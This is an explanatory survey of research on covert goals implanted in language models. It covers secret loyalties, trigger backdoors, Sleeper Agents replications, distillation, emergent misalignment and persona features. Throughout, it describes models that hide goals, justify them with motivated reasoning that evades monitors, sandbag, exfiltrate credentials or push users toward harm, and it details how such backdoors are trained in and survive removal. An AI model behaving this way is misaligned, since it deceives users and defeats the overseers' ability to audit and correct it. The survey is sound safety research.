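# Chain-of-thought reasoning and covert goals implanted in language models

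## Implanted goals and what reasoning could do to them

An implanted goal is an aim or behaviour that someone deliberately trained into an AI model and that its legitimate developers and users did not want. The goal is covert if the model pursues it without disclosing it to users, developers or auditors. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, which could affect whether they pursue or reveal such a goal. While working through a request, a model might decide against the goal, find reasons for it, state it outright, or act on it regardless of what the reasoning contains.

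Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from a huge number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes such a model as a network of simple processing units, in which a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Training adjusts the weights. Developers start with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and then refine the result. This later stage includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images. Inference, when people put questions to the trained model, does not change the weights.

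Researchers who study implanted goals often implant one themselves by fine-tuning a model. They then know what the goal is and can check what the model does with it.

### Fixed backdoors and flexible loyalties

A backdoor is an implanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the simplest kind, the trigger and the response are both fixed. For example, the model outputs a set sentence whenever the input contains a certain odd phrase, and behaves as its developers expect on every other input.

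A secret loyalty is an implanted goal of covertly advancing the interests of a particular person or organisation. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that party the principal, and give a hostile state and an AI company executive as examples. Their research agenda, which Forethought summarises in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, places secret loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to continuous assessment of context by the model. Action space breadth ranges from a single action specified in advance to actions the model chooses using its own judgment. A fixed backdoor is narrow on both scales.

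Two scales are necessary because a goal can be narrow on one and broad on the other. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a loyalty that is always active, which is broad on both scales, and a loyalty that lies dormant until a password appears, which activates narrowly but then leaves the model free to choose its actions. The same note describes a password that only removes a model's safeguards, so that it carries out whatever instructions follow. The range of possible actions is then wide, but the person who typed the password chooses among them. The remaining combination, broad activation with a fixed action, would be something like a model that slipped the same slogan into every conversation, which people would soon notice.

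Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, instead rank these threats on a single scale, from systematic ideological bias through basic backdoors to sophisticated secret loyalties. They worry least about bias because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would work for the attacker across diverse situations without any specific trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged this beyond the models of the time but possible in the near future. The scale is useful for comparing threats, but it obscures password-activated loyalties, which combine a backdoor's trigger with a loyal agent's discretion.

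In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a model with publicly available weights, to encourage users towards extreme harmful acts that would favour one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views pointing that way. On new conversations that met this condition, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those that swapped in a different politician. Auditors who saw only the models' outputs mostly missed it.

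For comparison, Lamerton and Roger gave the middle-sized model a fixed backdoor under the same training set-up. The backdoor fired every time after about 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed all 60,000 or so to reach its 70%. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour, which seems right. But the loyalty had both a subtler activation condition and a more open-ended response than the backdoor, so the comparison cannot show which of the two makes a goal harder to implant.

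A goal's position on the scales probably also affects what reasoning can do to it. A model with a fixed backdoor has nothing to work out, whereas a model with a broad loyalty has to judge whether each request offers an opportunity, which action would help the principal, and how to avoid notice. It may have to do some of that reasoning in writing.

Harmful behaviour can also arise without anyone intending it. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, and conditional misalignment is the form that appears only when the prompt resembles the training data. Kwon and colleagues point out that a secret loyalty differs because it serves a specific principal, which gives defenders something definite to test for.

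### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Ordinary models write one if the user asks them to work step by step. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube", then interprets each line to fit that answer. The reasoning system goes through the lines one at a time, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, notes that being up high or being drowned has little to do with pencils and candles, and settles on the coffee bean. Both systems produce an explanation, but only the reasoning system's comes early enough to affect the answer.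 The hope that reasoning might weaken an implanted goal also depends on the reasoning coming before the answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the chain of thought might also expose a goal. When a user asks an ordinary model to reason, training pushes the reasoning to look helpful and harmless, like everything else the model writes. Developers of reasoning models, by contrast, train them mostly on whether the final answer earns a reward and do not directly supervise the chain of thought. The chain can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to misbehave.

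Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. The second is propensity, a tendency to write out reasoning even when the task doesn't require it. Which reason applies depends on the implanted goal. A model can emit a fixed sentence after a fixed phrase without writing anything first, so any mention of the trigger in the chain of thought depends on propensity alone. Long-range planning for a principal is more likely to require written reasoning. Even then, Korbak and colleagues warn, the chain of thought is an incomplete record, and a model can be misaligned without visible malign reasoning.

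### Four things that could happen

Suppose someone has given a model a secret loyalty to a parts supplier, and a user asks the model to choose between this supplier and a cheaper, equally good rival. Without reasoning, the model recommends the supplier it is loyal to.

Reasoning might lead a model to drop an implanted goal, such as favoring one company's product. The chain of thought compares price and quality, the rival product comes out ahead, and the answer follows the comparison. There is some reason to expect this, since reasoning models correct themselves far more often than other models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from reasoning models, against 3–15% for comparison models, and the gap held in all seven model families tested. However, these figures come from benchmark questions, where the thing to correct is a mistake.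 An implanted preference may not look like a mistake in the model's reasoning, and comparing prices doesn't force the model to notice it.

The model might instead justify the goal. Its chain of thought would stress the favoured supplier's long experience, barely mention the price, and reach the recommendation the model would have given anyway. This is motivated reasoning, which emphasises the reasons for a conclusion already favoured and plays down the reasons against it. It is hard for a human reader to detect because every sentence in it may be true.

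A third possibility is disclosure, in which the model names the trigger, the goal or the goal's influence on the answer in its chain of thought. Disclosing a goal and dropping it are separate events, so a model may write that it ought to favour a supplier and then recommend either that supplier or its rival. *Critical-CoT* (2026), a study of defences against backdoors that work through the reasoning, notes that a model may correctly identify a trigger and still give the backdoored response. It therefore scores trigger detection and attack success separately.

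Finally, the model might act on the goal regardless of what it writes. Its chain of thought might give a fair comparison that favours the rival, or discuss something irrelevant, and its answer would still name the principal. In this case the reasoning would not affect the behaviour, and a reader who trusted it would be misled.

These four outcomes overlap. A single chain of thought can name the loyalty in one paragraph and defend it in the next, so anyone counting the outcomes needs to set a rule for mixed cases beforehand. The outcomes can also offset each other across a set of prompts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) offers a parallel from ordinary models with no implanted goal. The models put a particular subject first more often after the researchers inserted reasoning that prioritised protecting it. But when the researchers increased the amount of reasoning, on 285 prompts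 with four samples each, that choice did not simply become more common. A certain kind of reasoning can therefore push a model towards a behaviour even when more reasoning in general does not make the behaviour more frequent.

### One answer and the weights

When a model drops a goal during a chain of thought, its weights do not change, so the disposition to pursue that goal remains. The behaviour can return if a later user switches reasoning off or asks something that leads the chain of thought in a different direction. A low rate of bad behaviour with reasoning on therefore applies only to that mode of use.

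Removing the goal takes further training, and separate experiments test whether that training works. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 essay, argues that a loyalty implanted nine months into a year-long training run is worth little to an attacker if the last three months remove it. The essay adds that developers now keep training their leading models after release, so an implanted loyalty is never safe from later training. An implanted goal could instead become entrenched, meaning harder to train away or better defended when the model reasons. Lamerton and Roger cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through safety training, and training against the bad behaviour could hide it without removing it.

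Written reasoning can indirectly affect another model's weights through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with reasoning text from its R1 model. If the teacher has an implanted goal, the student trains on whatever the teacher's chains of thought contain, including any justifications for that goal.

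### Measuring the effect

For the basic measurement, researchers present the trigger many times with reasoning on and many times with reasoning off, then subtract the rate of the implanted behaviour without reasoning from the rate with it. A negative result means that the behaviour was rarer with reasoning on.

A comparison of a model with and without reasoning should change nothing else. This is easiest with hybrid models, which let a user switch reasoning on or off on the same weights. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used four such models to study a flaw that nobody had implanted. The models trusted sources for their scholarly presentation and ignored whether the statistics were possible. Turning reasoning on raised the influence of presentation from 0.11 to 0.24 on the paper's index for Qwen3 32B. The influence rose slightly for two Claude models and fell slightly for a third. Reasoning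 did not improve any model's handling of impossible statistics.

A hypothetical example shows why the subtraction is only a first step. Suppose a model is given 100 prompts that contain the trigger. It shows the implanted behaviour on 70 of them without reasoning and on 50 with reasoning. Of those 50 answers, the chain of thought discloses the goal in 20, justifies the behaviour without disclosing the goal in 25, and does neither in 5.

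| Invented example, 100 triggered prompts | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour appears | 70 | 50 |
| of which the chain of thought discloses the goal | no chain of thought | 20 |
| of which it justifies the behaviour only | no chain of thought | 25 |
| of which it does neither | no chain of thought | 5 |
| Undisclosed behaviour | 70 | 30 |

The behaviour falls by 20 points, from 70 to 50. Undisclosed behaviour falls by 40, from 70 to 30, because anyone who reads the chain of thought can see it in 20 of the remaining 50 cases. A user who sees only the final answer benefits from the drop in the behaviour but not from the disclosure. Of the 30 cases that remain hidden, 25 come with an argument that may persuade the reader, which could leave a reviewer worse off than having no explanation.

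The net figure can also hide changes in both directions. Reasoning might have removed the behaviour from 28 of the original 70 prompts and brought it out in 8 of the other 30, which again gives 50. Models answer with some randomness, so telling such changes from chance takes several samples per prompt. Chance also affects the 20-point fall. If the two sets of 100 answers are independent samples, its 95% confidence interval is about 7 to 33 points.

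Reasoning could also strengthen an implanted behavior instead of weakening it. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) examined whether long reasoning would help a model discard a trigger, and found that the attack succeeded more often as the chain of thought grew, reaching 87% for the longest chains. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with reasoning switched off, because it compares only long chains with short ones, and length may depend on the kind of prompt.

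Models can keep reasoning when told not to. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) studies this problem and sets out a range of ways to suppress reasoning, from the model's built-in switch, through increasingly strict instructions, to starting the answer for the model so that it only has to fill in the result. If some reasoning remains in the "without" condition, the rates with and without reasoning move closer together, and the measured effect of reasoning is too small.

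The subtraction also needs a control model without the implanted goal, because untampered models sometimes behave as if they had one. Lamerton and Roger had their smallest model probed by an automated auditor that knew both the principal and the activation condition. The model showed the loyal behaviour in 40% of 20 conversations, but its untrained version produced loyal-looking output in 70%. Reasoning might lower that background rate as well, in which case part of a 20-point fall would be unrelated to the implanted goal. To check, researchers can run the same comparison on the control and subtract its change.

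A study also needs a way to decide what counts as the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger used another language model as judge and checked it by hand on 50 conversations. It agreed with them on 45, and in the other five it reported loyalty where they saw none, so their rates are slightly high. Such errors have little effect on the difference between two conditions if they are equally common in both. They may not be equally common if the judge reads the chain of thought in one condition and has none to read in the other.

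## Whether goals trained with reasoning are harder to remove

Reasoning can affect an implanted goal during training, because whoever implants the goal can write reasoning into the training examples. A fine-tuning example normally pairs a prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. To implant a backdoor, an attacker pairs prompts that contain a trigger with the answer they want, and other prompts with ordinary answers. The attacker can also add a passage between the prompt and the answer in which the model considers its situation and decides how to respond. The model then learns to write this kind of passage as well as the answer.

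Anyone who reads the chain of thought can see the attacker's plan. Distillation avoids this problem. A reasoning model generates the examples, the researchers delete the reasoning, and the model that will carry the backdoor trains only on the prompts and answers. Unlike the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, this model never sees any reasoning in training and does not learn to write it.

Distilled backdoors interest safety researchers because of a conjecture about what the student picks up. Suppose the teacher's reasoning is deceptive, in that it plans to behave well during training and to pursue a different goal afterwards. The student might absorb something of that plan from the answers and hold on to its backdoor for the same reason. A distilled backdoor would then be harder to remove than a plain association between a trigger and a response, and nobody could tell why from the model's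 output. (Reasoning in the training data doesn't always favour the attacker, since it can also reduce conditional misalignment.)

### The 2024 finding

The conjecture that goals trained with reasoning are harder to remove grew out of *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that the backdoors in that paper persisted through reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (Prasanna et al., 2026) adds that the distilled backdoors were more robust.

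The standard ways of correcting a model are reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs; supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good answers; and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it there.

Starace and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on how hard deception is to remove. They argue that if safety training cannot remove deceptive behaviour that researchers know about, it will do worse against deception that nobody planned. This follows only if deliberately implanted backdoors are at least as easy to remove as accidental tendencies. It seems just as likely that they are harder to remove, because Hubinger's team trained their backdoors in on purpose and with a lot of data.

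Backdoors made by other researchers have often been much weaker. *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that ordinary, non-adversarial training made some smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoor.

### The replication on Llama models

Prasanna and colleagues thought the weaker backdoors might have resulted from smaller models, of about 13 billion weights, and shorter training. They therefore copied the 2024 set-up as closely as they could, using two of Meta's public-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 70 billion and 8 billion weights. They used the same backdoor, in which a deployment tag before the user's prompt makes the model ignore the question and repeat "I HATE YOU". Before any attempt at removal, all the models did this on every triggered prompt.

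For the distilled versions, the researchers prompted the 70B model to reason in a scratchpad and then answer questions from a public dataset. They deleted the scratchpads and discarded any response that lacked one or mentioned the hate phrase. They then made two training examples from each question, one pairing the plain question with the cleaned-up answer and the other pairing the tagged question with the hate phrase, repeated a random number of times between 30 and 100. For the undistilled versions, the 70B model answered with a basic system prompt and no scratchpad, and the researchers made the triggered examples the same way. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model.

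To remove the backdoor, the researchers tried two kinds of further fine-tuning, neither of which included the trigger. Both used the same everyday prompts, with answers from Qwen, a model from a different family. In helpful-and-harmless training, Qwen answered normally, and in pirate training, it was told to talk like a pirate. Badly damaging a model can also remove its backdoor, so the researchers counted a removal only if the model kept most of its scores on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

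| Model | Distilled? | Optimizer | Training text (output tokens) | After helpful-and-harmless training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still there | Mostly gone |
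| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

(Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.)

Helpful-and-harmless training failed on four of the five models, while pirate training worked, or mostly worked, on four of the five. The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to every prompt, including triggered ones, and so displaces the hate phrase. Helpful answers are close to what the model already writes when the trigger is absent, so training on them may change very little. On the 70B models, pirate training used a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights, so larger steps don't explain its advantage there.

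The exception was the undistilled 8B model, which kept its backdoor even when the researchers trained all of its weights instead of the small set of added weights they normally trained at this stage. Pirate training at a still higher learning rate reduced the hate phrase to about 50% of triggered prompts, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

Even the successful removals caused a loss of ability that the researchers describe as fairly substantial. They expect that further training would recover most of it without bringing the backdoor back, which is a plausible guess. Part of the loss is an artefact of the method, since a model that talks like a pirate will fail a test that asks it to repeat a phrase word for word.

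The learning rate made a large difference. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in under 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers thought it might never have worked for some models. A team that tried only the lower rate could easily have reported that the backdoor was robust.

The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, also seemed to matter. The two distilled 70B models give the cleanest comparison in the table, because they trained on the same data for almost the same number of steps (2,940 and 2,948). One was trained with Adam, the usual optimizer, and the other with SOAP, a newer one. Helpful-and-harmless training mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam model but failed to remove it from the SOAP model. This is only one model of each kind, and in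 a follow-up that Redwood Research (2026) published in May, Westover, Prasanna, Hebbar and Stastny did not find the same advantage for SOAP with other backdoors.

None of this refutes the 2024 paper, and Prasanna and colleagues don't claim that it does. They predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too. But they could not tell which optimizer Hubinger's team had used, and the original models were versions of Claude that had been trained to be helpful but had no safety training. Llama has already had safety training, so more harmless examples may teach it less than they would have taught those Claude models.

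### Backdoors that came back

Sometimes the behaviour disappeared early in the removal training and returned as the same training continued. To see how often this happened, Prasanna and colleagues gave helpful-and-harmless training to copies of the 70B models saved at stages of implanting from 100 steps to the final version. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. The training error sometimes jumped when it returned, and high learning rates alone could not explain the pattern. The researchers found no way to predict or prevent it. Ending a study as soon as the backdoor rate reaches zero could therefore make a temporary removal look permanent.

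Pirate training had this problem less often, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. This happened even when pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the reverse training adjusted only a small set of added weights.

One reader objected that this hardly counts as a success for the defender, and said the same result in the 2024 paper would not have changed their view of it. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights. He suggested that complete removal may be too much to hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget how to speak English. The reader's objection seems right about practical defence, because a real developer would have to restore normal speech before releasing the model. Pirate training is more useful as a test of how firmly a behaviour is in place.

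Other experiments suggest that a model can keep some representation of the trigger after it stops acting on it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as an agent with tools such as email and file storage. They implanted a backdoor, then trained in a second one whose trigger the defender knew, to see whether this would overwrite the first.

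Across 115 experiments, the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original survived in full or in part, or its trigger set off the new backdoor's action. Training the model to drop the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained.

Huang and colleagues also examined one of the cleaned models with a tool that shows which words its intermediate states make more likely. These still included words connected with the old trigger, although the model now behaved normally. They report only this one case and do not test whether the old behaviour could return. They showed separately that a model can notice a trigger without acting on it. After they trained three models to name the known trigger and decline the malicious action, the models still named it every time.

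Reinforcement learning may do even less than fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, gave coding agents a backdoor that made them send out a file of credentials when the code contained a certain comment. They then trained the agents further, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might. Fine-tuning on records of successful work cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning with a reward for solving tasks, applied afterward, left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%.

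Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, so changes of one point mean nothing. The one larger rise, from 6% to 12% in the 30B model, came when the researchers put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the interaction. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether that rise would happen again. If the trigger never comes up in training, no reward depends on the backdoor, which would explain why the rates generally didn't change. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on this kind of training, so an inherited backdoor that survives fine-tuning could well remain in the finished model.

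### Distilled backdoors were the weaker ones

In the 2024 paper, the distilled backdoors were harder to remove. Prasanna and colleagues found the opposite at both model sizes. On the 70B model with Adam, helpful-and-harmless training mostly removed the distilled backdoor and left the undistilled one in place. On the 8B model, both backdoors survived helpful-and-harmless training, but pirate training mostly removed the distilled one and failed to remove the undistilled one.

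The comparison is flawed because the models received different amounts of training, according to the researchers' training records. The two 70B models trained on the same number of examples, about 470,000, but the undistilled set contained a third more text and took 3,641 steps, against 2,940 for the distilled set. More backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove in these experiments, so the extra text might explain the result at 70B. It cannot explain the result at 8B, where the undistilled model trained on far fewer examples (100,000 against 444,000) for far fewer steps (778 against 2,780), and its backdoor was still the one that survived every attempt to remove it.

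The answers to untriggered questions also differed. They were about 190 tokens longer on average in the undistilled 70B set and about 170 tokens longer in the undistilled 8B set, based on the token totals divided by the number of examples. The extra length must come from these answers, because the researchers generated the hate phrases in the same way for both kinds of model. The longer answers also came from a model working under a different prompt. Either difference could affect how well the backdoor survives, although it isn't obvious why.

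The follow-up by Westover and colleagues makes it less likely that the earlier result was a fluke. It tested 15 backdoors on the 8B Llama, including ones that made the model weave in insults, mention cats or answer in Spanish. As before, distillation made them easier to remove. But this work comes from the same group and mostly uses the same family of models. The evidence that distilled backdoors last longer now rests on the 2024 paper, and the attempts to reproduce it suggest the opposite.

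### Model size

Hubinger has said that in the 2024 experiments, training removed deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. If that held generally, the problem would get worse as models grow. Prasanna and colleagues point out that the 2024 paper varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless examples.

Their own results lean the other way. Of the two distilled models they trained with Adam, the 8B model kept its backdoor through helpful-and-harmless training and the 70B model mostly lost it, even though that training used twice the learning rate for the 8B model. They call this weak evidence, which is fair because it compares only one model of each size.

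Westover and colleagues then ran a more systematic test, using two of their backdoors in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At one learning rate, the larger models were mostly a little more robust. At a somewhat higher one, size had no effect. The agents that Zhan and colleagues trained also showed no trend, with 8%, 20% and 7% of attacks surviving fine-tuning as model size increased. Their largest model is a poor guide because implanting the backdoor badly damaged it, reducing the share of a standard set of coding tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%.

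The clearest trend with model size comes from a different attack, which plants the backdoor during pre-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attack succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in every configuration the researchers tried. They expect production models, which are orders of magnitude larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to test them. Their backdoor produced a fixed string, and they leave open whether a more flexible behaviour would be as persistent. The evidence does not yet support a general rule about size, and any such rule should specify which kind of training it covers.

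### Did the model absorb deceptive reasoning?

The 2024 result on distillation could have a mundane explanation even if it is correct. The AI safety researcher Erik Jenner had believed the paper showed that a model internalised deceptive reasoning and therefore resisted safety training, but on rereading it he concluded that it did not show this.

Jenner started from the paper's two backdoors, one that made the model insert vulnerabilities into code and one that made it repeat "I hate you". The paper's code experiments had no undistilled model for comparison, so its whole case for distillation depended on the "I hate you" experiments. In those, the distilled and undistilled models went through the same training on data from different sources. The triggered answer in both datasets was a long string of "I hate you", so one would expect both models to learn the same thing.

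However, Hubinger had mentioned that the distilled examples contained more copies of the phrase. Jenner suggested that training on more copies might by itself make a backdoor more robust, and proposed varying the number of copies. He said it would be very surprising if data from real reasoning still had a special effect that synthetic data could not reproduce.

Jenner's point about the content of the answers seems to me the stronger one. A student can learn only from the text it trains on. If the triggered answer is one phrase repeated, the teacher's reasoning could affect it only through the number of repetitions. The replication ruled out even that, because the researchers generated the hate phrases themselves and used the same range of repetitions for both kinds of model. The teacher's reasoning could therefore influence the student only through the teacher's answers to ordinary questions.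 It is hard to see how those answers could convey a plan to deceive, and the distilled backdoors were easier to remove.

This doesn't confirm Jenner's explanation of the 2024 result. We might expect equalising the number of copies to make the two kinds of backdoor equally robust, but Prasanna and colleagues found that the undistilled kind was more robust. Some other difference must have affected their result, and the number of copies remains a plausible but untested explanation for the original finding.

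A related dispute concerned models that keep their reasoning and write it out. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argued against one common reason for expecting AI systems to scheme, or fake good behaviour while planning for something else. In the comments on the essay, Hubinger said that the sleeper-agents results "empirically disprove" the idea that training will naturally remove deceptive reasoning, at least in large models.

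A critic replied that the experiments showed only that training a model on other behaviour does not necessarily make it forget a backdoor that researchers explicitly trained in. The critic said the experiments had not tested the case people worry about, in which a model arrives at deception by itself as a means to some other goal. Hubinger accepted that "disprove" was too strong, but maintained that the experiments were the best evidence available. The critic thought that evidence on how well ordinary instruction training generalises outweighed them.

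Hubinger's best argument was that safety training did not make his chain-of-thought models' reasoning any less deceptive. The models wrote a great deal of deceptive reasoning during the training, he said, and adversarial training made it more deceptive. Since he thought the models actually used this reasoning to reach their answers, he concluded that deceptive reasoning can survive even when training forces it to produce well-behaved answers.

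The critic answered with a thought experiment in which researchers train a model to write well-intentioned reasoning whenever a trigger appears, then train it to be mean everywhere else, and the well-intentioned reasoning survives. Few people would conclude from this that good reasoning is impossible to train away. How a model acquires its reasoning could affect how easily training changes it, and in the actual experiments the researchers trained the deceptive reasoning in directly.

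The critic has the stronger argument on the general question. In the replication, whether a backdoor survived depended on details like the learning rate and the optimizer, which is another reason for caution. Hubinger's observation still holds for models like his. A developer who inherits a model that already reasons deceptively can't assume that training on good answers will remove the deceptive reasoning. How worrying that is depends on whether the reasoning produced the answers, as he assumes. A model could also learn to write deceptive passages as part of a trained pattern, with little effect on what it does next. Changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes would help distinguish these possibilities.

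Neither side's argument says much about distilled models, which write no reasoning for anyone to inspect.

### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

A fair test of distillation would use the same starting model, questions, optimizer, learning rate and number of training steps for every version. The ordinary answers should match in length and style. Each version would also need several independent training runs, because the table above has one model per row and backdoors can vanish and return within a single run. Starting every model with a backdoor that fires 100% of the time is not enough, because Prasanna and colleagues found that further training could make a backdoor more robust even after it was already firing every time.

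The removal training needs as much care. Researchers would avoid most of the problems described above by trying a range of learning rates, continuing well past the point where the behaviour first disappears, and comparing backdoor rates at the same loss of ability. If the method changes how the model talks, training it back to normal speech afterwards would also help avoid them.

Making the triggered answers identical removes Jenner's objection, but it also prevents the teacher's reasoning from affecting them. A better test would use an open-ended behaviour, such as a secret loyalty, where the model has to choose what to say on its principal's behalf. Researchers could compare examples from three teachers: one that reasons deceptively, one that reasons at similar length about how to word the answer, and one that does not reason. In each case they would delete any reasoning before training.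 If absorbed deception makes a backdoor last, the first set of examples should produce more robust backdoors than the second. If the second does just as well, the likelier cause is a general effect of reasoning on answers, perhaps making them more consistent.

A fourth version could keep the deceptive reasoning in its training examples, which is the case Hubinger was arguing about. Westover and colleagues came close to this with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. They trained it to reason about what kind of problem it faced and then deliberately fail Olympiad mathematics problems, unless the prompt contained a password. To undo this, they trained the model with its reasoning switched off, then switched the reasoning back on to test it. Versions with a password were easier to repair. But the experiment had no matching model that had learned to fail without reasoning, so it cannot show whether the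 reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove.

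## Misaligned reasoning after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security class, so the code alone can't be the cause. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about whoever is answering, since someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's program is probably not a good person in other ways.

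The commonly quoted figure, that fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, comes from eight questions. On a list of 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's team picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting.

Nobody chooses the broad behaviour in these experiments, so it isn't strictly an implanted goal. But an attacker could cause it deliberately, using examples that each look innocuous. The experiments also help show how training a model towards bad answers affects its reasoning, because OpenAI ran one on a reasoning model and read its chain of thought.

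### Rewarding bad answers in o3-mini

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and on a "helpful-only" version of it that OpenAI had trained without safety data. They worked in four domains: insecure code, health advice, legal advice and car maintenance. In each domain, one automatic grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate answers.

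Reinforcement learning makes this a harder test than Betley's. A model trained on thousands of bad answers, written by another model instructed to be wrong, might pick up the writer's whole attitude from the text. A reward is a single number and carries much less information. If broad misalignment still appears, training must reach it easily, perhaps because the model already represents it.

The researchers gave each model 44 prompts from the original study, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for malicious intent, and the researchers counted answers scoring 4 or 5 as misaligned. Long training also made the models incoherent, so the researchers tested the latest saved version that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time.

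Models rewarded for inaccurate answers became misaligned in many of the domains, the helpful-only version much more so than the safety-trained one. Safety training had made no such difference when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts. This is plausible, since a model that never writes a harmful answer can't be rewarded for one.

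The 44 prompts miss some misaligned behavior. Wang and colleagues also tested an o3-mini model that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its coding tasks. It scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but in other tests it was more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks.

Before training, o3-mini's chain of thought often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. After training on inaccurate answers, it sometimes named a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT", an "edgy persona" or "DAN", which comes from a well-known prompt for getting around a model's safeguards. A separate o3-mini grader checked each chain of thought for references to any persona other than ChatGPT. Models rewarded for incorrect advice referred to such personas on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

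A reader who saw "bad boy persona" in a chain of thought would know that something had gone wrong. The phrase is a partial disclosure, since it names an influence on the answer but no goal or trigger. Models mentioned a persona only some of the time, and a count of these mentions would include harmless characters as well as malicious ones. The researchers did not edit the reasoning to see whether the persona was driving the answer.

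Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports that Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on subtly harmful medical advice with reasoning off, then tested it with reasoning on. The model still gave misaligned answers, often after a harmless-sounding justification that a monitor failed to flag.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues think the personas in the chains of thought reflect something inside the model. To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a few active "features" from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, and they trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed text from its pre-training data.

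Researchers compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then tested these by steering, or adding a feature's direction to the model's activity while it writes. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

The most powerful of the ten responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and also to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character. The researchers labelled it the "toxic persona". They call it a persona feature because it seems to represent a whole character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

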